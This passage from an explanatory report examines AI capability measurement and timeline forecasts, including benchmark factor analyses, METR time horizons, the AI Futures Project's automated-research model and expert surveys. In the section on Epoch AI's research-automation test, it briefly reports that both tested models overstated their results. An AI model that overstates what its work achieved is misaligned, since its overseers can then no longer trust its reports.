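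The psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed a stricter standard in 2011, after IBM's Watson computer beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Experts on human intelligence would write a new set of IQ tests, and in the harder version of the challenge, the machine's makers could not adapt the machine to those tests. Ilić and Gignac think modern language models meet this standard to some extent, since developers know they shouldn't train on the tests. Unsolved research problems come closer to the standard, because no training text contains the answer.

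### A general factor among AI models

Even if human and machine scores are not comparable, AI models might have a general factor of their own, so that a model's result on one test helps to predict its results on others. Ilić and Gignac downloaded the scores of 3,862 language models in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They used 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Both figures are higher than those for people.

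The tests themselves explain part of the difference. Half of the 12 had 300 questions or more, and long tests contain less random error, which raises the correlations between them. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. All 12 were in text, and none covered spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, so they had more in common than the parts of a full IQ test. But the verbal parts of a leading human IQ test correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, so the models' factor still seems unusually strong.

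The factor may mostly reflect how much developers invested in each model. Models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, tended to have higher general scores (a correlation of 0.54). Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor represents intelligence or "achievement", meaning what a model has learned in training. Sühr and colleagues likewise suspect that scores on different benchmarks may correlate because of model size and the amount of training data.

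A general factor among models also can't show whether they all lack some ability. If every model scores zero on a test of remembering yesterday's conversation, those scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with scores on other tests. The general factor could therefore be as strong among models as among people and still cover fewer abilities.

Krakauer tracked the factor over time, using 39 models from major developers, released between February 2019 and December 2025, and 14 benchmarks. More than half of the scores were missing, so most of his analysis uses the four or five benchmarks with the best coverage. He applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of the benchmarks that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. When K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, this first component captures a share of

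(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

Four uncorrelated benchmarks would give 25%, and four perfectly correlated ones would give 100%. Among models from 2023 and early 2024, the average correlation between benchmark scores was 0.90, which gives about 92%.

| Models released | Share on four benchmarks | Share on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 79% (3 models) | Too few models |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
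| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| From September 2024 | 64% (4 models) | Too few models |

The fall to 64% rests on only four models. Four models can differ from one another in at most three independent ways, so the first component would capture at least a third of the variation even if the benchmarks had nothing in common. Krakauer calls the result descriptive and says he cannot test its significance. He also found no statistically reliable second factor in any period he could test.

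The drop from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks is better supported, though each figure still comes from only seven models. Krakauer attributes it to specialisation. In 2023 developers were all training ever larger models of much the same kind, but some later concentrated on code or long chains of reasoning. Saturation could also cause such a drop, because once models score near a benchmark's maximum, the remaining differences between them are largely noise.

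Pooling all the models gives a share of 90% on the five benchmarks, but this figure is inflated because later models are better at everything. Any two benchmarks on which scores rise over time will correlate, even if nothing else connects them. Krakauer corrected for this by comparing each model with the typical score for its release date. The share fell to 77%, but every correlation stayed positive, so a general factor remains.

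Krakauer also infers trade-offs between skills, such as knowledge and coding, from negative correlations that appear once he subtracts the general component. That subtraction alone produces most of the pattern. When five benchmarks are weighted equally, the remainders sum to zero, so they should correlate at about −0.25 on average whatever the models are like, and he found −0.24. Much stronger negative correlations between individual pairs, such as school arithmetic and advanced science (−0.80), are better evidence of specialisation.

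### The uneven profile

Correlations between benchmarks are little help in judging whether a model is equally strong, relative to people, across different abilities. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had solved, or made progress on, 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Very few people could match that, and the model is unlikely to have seen solutions to open problems in its training data.

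A low score, like a high one, can misrepresent what a model can do. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% that year on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games that compares a player's efficiency with that of humans. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 0.4%. Part of the weakness came from the test set-up. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with two settings switched on, one of which let the model keep its earlier reasoning.

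Epoch AI tested whether models could do original research on AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the task, which was to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, GPT-5.6 Sol's invention achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, the best result among models that didn't know of that technique. Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%, according to Owen's full report of the same title (2026), and both models overstated their results. Two newer models that already knew of the human technique did better.

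This test was hard and covered only one technique. Epoch AI picked an idea that had already succeeded, and most human researchers trying to match a particular successful paper would presumably fail too. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. AI agents did all the engineering for two research questions, but the people who had written unpublished papers on the same questions rejected the agents' results. The paper also points out that the research benchmarks on which agents do well use narrow tasks with easily verifiable answers. That may be why AI has done so much better in mathematics, since a computer can check a proof but can't check whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

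The gap may not last. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is an evaluation of public models by the research organisation METR. It found in November that abilities useful for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. The mathematics also came from an unreleased model, so part of the contrast may reflect a difference between models.

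AI's abilities are uneven, which counts against Amodei's expectation that it will overtake workers in order of intellectual ability. It has solved problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve, yet it plays simple games far less efficiently than people do.

An average can hide such gaps. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated the AGI scores of Hendrycks and colleagues with a formula that can penalise imbalance:

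M_p = ((s_1^p + s_2^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Each s is the score on one ability. When p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as p falls, the weakest abilities count for more. Fourati averaged the results for p between −1 and 1. GPT-5 scored 24% on this measure, compared with the 58% he gives as its ordinary average, and GPT-4 scored 7%, compared with 27%.

The size of the penalty depends heavily on how the formula handles zeros. At p = 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and a single zero would make the whole score zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. This gave GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, whereas replacing them with 1% would have given about 39%. Fourati penalises imbalance because a system's weakest part can limit the whole, which is true of some jobs but not others.

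Defenders of the forecasts can reply that a machine with uneven abilities may still outperform most people at most paid mental work. One at the 99.9th percentile in mathematics and the 60th in planning still beats most people at both. Employers can also work around some weaknesses, for example by giving a model without lasting memory notes to read before each task.

The effect of a model's remaining weakness depends on how the parts of a job fit together. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and a model succeeds 99% of the time on each of nine steps but only half the time on the tenth. It completes the whole task 46% of the time. If a person who succeeds 99% of the time takes over the tenth step, the rate rises to 90%, and the machine still does the other nine steps.

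*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on tasks from its real work. The six included the two models that led Epoch AI's capabilities index. Epoch AI's researchers are specialists, though, so a model could fail to match them and still do the same tasks better than most people would.

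## Projecting the date from trends

A test score shows how a machine compares with people today. To project when AI will reach a target score, a forecaster fits a line to past scores and extends it to the target. The calculation is quick, but the projected date can shift by years depending on which scores the forecaster uses and what shape of line they fit.

### A straight line through IQ scores

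Jaš (2025), in *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, took the best score each month on TrackingAI's two tests, from May 2024 to September 2025. The top score rose from about 80 to about 140 on the public Mensa Norway test, and from about 70 to about 125 on the unpublished offline test. He fitted a straight line to each series and extended it by 12 months:

score = a + b × months

Here a is the starting score and b is the gain per month. His projected dates imply a gain of about 3.3 points a month on the Mensa test and 2.6 on the offline test.

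| Projected score | People who score higher | Date on the Mensa line | Date on the offline line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | December 2024 | April 2025 |
| 120 | 9.1% | June 2025 | November 2025 |
| 140 | 0.38% | November 2025 | June 2026 |
| 145 | 0.13% | | September 2026 |
| 160 | 0.003% | May 2026 | |
| 170 | 0.00015% | September 2026 | |

Jaš concludes that by late 2026, AI models will surpass the cognitive abilities of more than 99.87% of living people based on the offline estimate, or more than 99.99% based on the Mensa estimate.

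Jaš's trend line for the Mensa test reaches the test's maximum score of 145 around the start of 2026, so the later scores of 160 and 170 that he projects are impossible on that test. In April 2026, his line was at about 157, while the best model scored 150 on TrackingAI's extended scale. A shortfall like this at a test's ceiling is not evidence that AI progress had slowed.

A ceiling also flattens any trend line that includes scores from after a model reaches it. Suppose a model's real level keeps rising by 3.3 points a month after it reaches the ceiling of 145. A forecaster who uses only the next 12 months of scores will find no progress, and one who uses the six months on either side of that point will find half the true rate.

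Extending the scale does not solve the problem. Only about one person in 670,000 would score above 170, so a sample of a few thousand people would almost certainly include none. Test makers therefore could not learn which puzzles such people can solve.

The offline line is the better of the two, since Jaš himself suspects that leaked questions made the Mensa line steeper. The offline line gave 120 for November 2025, when Grok-4 had already scored 126, so progress was slightly ahead of the line. But a straight line assumes that each IQ point is an equal step, which the IQ scale does not guarantee. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps. If he is right, the same progress can look steady on one scale and explosive on another.

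### Time horizons

METR measures an AI model by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. A 12-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, and the model may finish them much faster.

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR first times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which can be written as:

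chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half, so H is the 50% time horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that the 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always much shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours, roughly ten times the 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes.

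| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
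| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About one working week | |

The first five rows come from METR (2026), which re-measured 14 models that January on a larger set of 228 tasks. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The last figure comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites The Information's account of METR's November update.

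Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters describe the trend by its doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. With the enlarged task set, METR found 196 days for the whole period, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The November 2026 figure is about 3.6 months. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. Changing the set shortened the post-2023 figure from 165 to 131 days, largely because horizon estimates for GPT-4 fell by 35–57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

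### From a doubling time to a date

If the doubling time stays constant, the wait until a target is

t = doubling time × log2(target ÷ current)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. If the current horizon is 40 hours (one working week) and the target is 2,000 hours (about one working year), the horizon must grow by a factor of 50, which takes 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 20 months, so starting from November 2026, the horizon would reach a working year in July 2028.

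Requiring 80% success gives a later date. If the 80% horizon is still a tenth of the 50% horizon, it is now 4 hours, and reaching the target would take 9 more doublings.

| Doubling time | One-year tasks at 50% success | One-year tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | April 2028 | January 2029 |
| 3.6 months | July 2028 | July 2029 |
| 131 days | November 2028 | February 2030 |
| 196 days | November 2029 | September 2031 |

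Every row uses a doubling time that METR has reported, yet the dates range from April 2028 to September 2031. The target matters as much, since changing it from a working year to a working month moves the July 2028 date to July 2027.

An older example shows how quickly such dates become outdated. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* used a doubling time of 170 days and projected that 80% success on month-long tasks was four years away. Four years is 8.6 doublings at that rate, which would take only two years and seven months if each doubling took 3.6 months.

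The starting value is also uncertain. In its January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Few tasks were still too hard for the best models, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the set as nearly saturated. As a result, the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that its upper end is 12 times its lower end, a gap of 3.6 doublings, or 13 months at the latest pace.

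The speed of the trend is more certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon error of that size shifts a projected date by about four months. The check could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, in which case the doubling time could also be wrong.

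Doubling the time horizon may also represent more progress at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This casts doubt on the rapid growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, much of which fell in that easier range. The finding does not explain the growth since then, from one hour to about 40 hours, because difficulty rises steadily with task length in that range.

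### Adding feedback from AI research

A constant doubling time leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up the research that improves AI, making each doubling faster than the one before. If each doubling in the example above took 10% less time than the last, the horizon would reach a working year after about 16 months instead of 20. It would become infinite after 36 months, because the shrinking intervals add up to a finite total (3.6 ÷ 0.1). A few years of data are hardly enough to distinguish this curve from an ordinary exponential, yet the two soon lead to very different forecasts.

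The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has built the feedback into a model. Its central quantity is effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

More effective compute produces more capable AI, which writes code faster and has better "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. This speeds up research, which raises software efficiency and therefore effective compute, and the loop repeats.

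The modellers must also decide how much effective compute each milestone needs. The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They originally set its compute requirement using METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that this method has "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added company revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies) as alternatives.

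The simplest version of the uplift method uses the doubling formula again. Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimates in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of 5 months for the part of the uplift above 1:

t = 5 × log2((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. But the current uplift is uncertain. A METR experiment found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated 4. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027.

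The full model allows just as much disagreement. In August the three authors' median forecasts for the Automated Coder were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, assuming that companies go as fast as they technically can. Their 90th percentiles were 2030, 2050 and 2070. Kokotajlo's median had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the three months after the model's launch, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

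### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 the modellers got an apparently direct measurement of the feedback from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI is speeding up progress at one leading company. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

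METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4.

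METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Readers cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it.

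Some of the acceleration shows only in models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that one could argue from public models alone that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Scores for internal models rule out that reading. In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's evaluators also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research in July.

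### The November 2026 forecast

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is about the result of attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI. Three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their own model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

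All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast in the group, gave only a 50% chance of this before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. They think such a system could automate all white-collar work, but their forecast doesn't cover how soon employers would use it.

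| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight line through AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Trend in how far Anthropic's research tasks are automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

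The methods give fairly similar dates, but most of them draw on what Anthropic or its staff reported about a single company. An error in that data would therefore shift several of the dates at once.

The last row needs particular caution. The modellers run their simulation many times with different assumptions, and for this row they discarded every run without a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. Such a speed-up was very unlikely under the model, so the remaining runs are extreme cases. When the modellers also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later. They investigated why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Revising a forecast after such a surprise is sensible, but a model that was so wrong about the present gives weak support for a particular month in 2027.

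### Objections and replies

Past trends depended on inputs that may not keep growing as fast. Training compute needs chips, electricity and money, and it is hard to keep increasing all of them several-fold a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, expect growth in training compute and research staff to slow, and Redwood Research expected compute growth to slow by about the end of the decade. These modellers argue that AI research labour could more than make up for the slowdown.

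*METR Time Horizons* gives a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. Developers had recently shifted computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. They can raise its share of spending quickly while that share is small, but not once it is sizeable. The post estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months is also tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not begun by November 2026.

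Reinforcement learning also needs tasks with results that a computer can check, and such data is scarce for much office work. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the faster pace might not extend to work that is harder to check. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

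This is a strong objection to reading METR's chart as a countdown to the replacement of office workers in general. Many posts that share the chart present it that way, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The objection is weaker against the AI Futures Project, whose argument depends on AI automating AI research first. Much of that research consists of code and experiments with measurable results, but part of it is choosing what to investigate. The models' failure at designing evaluations suggests that they were still weak at that part.

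The remaining dispute is about bottlenecks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping researchers if overall progress has doubled. Training compute has not sped up, so software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. She then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

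If compute keeps growing as before, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of 12.

Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original time-horizon paper, considers what happens if AI speeds up coding alone. If other work took half of researchers' time and no amount of code could replace it, even instant coding would at most double their output. In Cotra's formula, by contrast, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Progress could therefore keep accelerating under her assumption but would level off under a strict bottleneck. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted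 the analysis behind that finding.

All these models also rest on few observations, and nobody has been able to check them against a record of similar forecasts that came true or failed. Sarma and colleagues call this lack of resolved forecasts a basic weakness of the field and want independent tests of influential models. The modellers answer that they use several methods, publish their assumptions and revise their dates both earlier and later. Extrapolation has sometimes underestimated progress too. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, but the longest had reached about 40 hours by November.

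## What experts expect when they are asked

Surveys collect dates from hundreds or thousands of people, who can weigh trends, obstacles and hunches as they like, whereas a trend projection reflects one modeller's choice of data and curve. In the largest survey of AI researchers, the overall forecast was an even chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2047, about two decades later than the dates company leaders tend to give. That year depends heavily on how the question was worded and how the organisers combined the answers.

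### How a survey produces a year

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, was published in a journal in October 2025, but it reports researchers' answers from October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described it as the most recent large survey of experts.

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. It found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. It asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and others about full automation of labour (FAOL), which covers every occupation.

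Each question also came in two forms. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years (or 10, 20 and 50 for FAOL). Each respondent therefore supplied three points on a curve that rises over time from 0% towards 100%.

The organisers fitted a smooth curve called a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This type of curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two points exactly but often misses the third. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but their fitted curve gave 99.98%. But the overall result barely changed when he used more flexible curves that pass through all three points.

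The last step is to average the curves:

F(t) = (F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t)) / n

Each respondent has an estimate of the chance that the milestone will arrive by a given year. The published year is the one in which the average of these estimates reaches 50%, which may differ from the date that the middle respondent would give.

| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance in the 2022 survey |
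|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| FAOL (every occupation) | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

Averaging gives a lot of weight to a confident minority. If five people put the chance at 0%, 0%, 5%, 60% and 95%, the average is 32%, although the middle answer is 5%. This matters most for the early FAOL date, as Adamczewski's table of the raw answers shows.

| Median raw answer | HLMI | FAOL |
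|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The typical respondent expected the chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) to reach 10% in 40 to 50 years, between 2063 and 2073. The published date of 2037 for a 10% chance comes from a minority who thought FAOL much more likely. Adamczewski prefers the median of the curves, but says he has very low confidence that this is an improvement.

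The two forms of the question also produce different dates. Grace and colleagues found that answers from people who supplied years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while answers from people who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines these two results, about 2040 and about 2057. The 17-year gap between them is slightly larger than the 10 to 15 years that Sarma and colleagues give for such effects, and larger than the much-discussed 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

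Although the forecast year itself is uncertain, that shift shows that researchers came to expect HLMI sooner during 2023. The organisers used the same wording and method in both years. They added four venues in 2023, but respondents from the two original venues answered much like the others. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date had moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060.

### Every task and every occupation

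Since occupations consist of tasks, full automation of labor (FAOL) should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), yet respondents put it 69 years later. Any added difficulty in combining tasks into a job shouldn't explain the gap, because workers do that too, and "every task" in the definition of HLMI should include it.

When Adamczewski reran the original method, the average chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) reached 20% in 2051 and did not reach 80% until 2843. The average chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had already passed 50% by 2051. Other surveys also found a gap between the two forecasts, of 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

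Differences between the two groups of respondents can't explain the 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, because the organisers assigned the questions at random. The questions also differed in their assumptions, as only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents who feared a war or a ban on AI research might therefore give a later date for FAOL, though such fears would have to be very strong to add that much. Before giving a date for FAOL, that group also had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest jobs to automate probably makes people give a later date for automating all jobs.

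Forecasts for a single job show a similar inconsistency. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Yet the median chance of HLMI within ten years was 10%, even though HLMI would include the ability to do AI research and everything else.

Another result favours the earlier dates. The organisers asked researchers how far their own area had moved towards human level since they started working in it. An area that covered a third of the distance in ten years would need another 20 at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But each projection covers only one area of AI, and machines could not do everything until the slowest area reached human level.

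Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pools the answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This summarizes the answers fairly, but the answers to the two wordings still contradict each other, and neither wording produced the 2073 date. The answers look more like guesses made on the spot, shaped largely by the wording, than settled estimates. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people.

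Of seven papers that quoted either result, Adamczewski found that six gave only the earlier date, for HLMI, and one gave both dates. The answer about occupations is at least as relevant to employment.

Definitions also get mixed up in retelling. Sarma and colleagues, discussing the 69-year gap, describe HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", but that wording comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Language models drafted most of the RAND report's text, and human researchers then checked and revised it. The older wording makes the gap look less strange, since doing most professions is much easier than doing all of them. It also comes closer than HLMI to the popular claim about average people, so a date of 2047 for HLMI doesn't contradict an early date for average intelligence.

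### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects forecasts from the same people every month. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, started it in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy organisations. Two other groups, members of the public and "superforecasters", answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency.

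Panellists earn more if their forecasts turn out to be accurate. The payment follows a proper scoring rule, which rewards people for stating what they actually believe. The best-known example is the Brier score:

penalty = (p − x)²

Here p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A panellist who believes the chance is 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 for stating 30% and 0.30 for stating 60%. Such a rule is of little use for forecasts about the 2050s, because panellists won't wait that long to be paid.

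In the first three waves of questions, in 2025, experts' forecasts fell well short of company leaders' predictions. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, compared with 10% for the median member of the public. The panel saw a starting figure of 2%, from a paper whose later version implied about 4%, so some experts might have given higher forecasts had they seen the later figure. Experts also disagreed widely. A quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%. Across all such questions, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

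In the eighth wave, from April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

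The 2050 date is therefore a conditional forecast, which leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Multiplying by 80% gives a rough overall figure:

| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these numbers, the overall chance passes 50% in about 2057. That date is approximate because the overall chance is the product of the medians of two separate answers. A footnote in the institute's post defines AGI differently, as outperforming the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so there is some doubt about which standard the panellists had in mind.

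Even so, the AI Futures Project's forecasters give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, while the median LEAP expert gives about 20% by 2039 for a standard that is in some ways lower. Timing could explain part of the difference, since the LEAP panel answered six months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. LEAP also requires a product on sale at a limited price, and a majority vote. These conditions might account for a few years of the gap, but hardly all of it.

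Superforecasters were slightly more cautious than experts in the first waves but slightly less cautious by the eighth, when their median AGI date was 2047. The institute also asked when AI would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

Experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations over nine months. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, experts' average forecast of the level AI would reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters' average rose nearly twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's hardly changed. The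 institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth wave of the survey, which asked about catastrophes and cybercrime.

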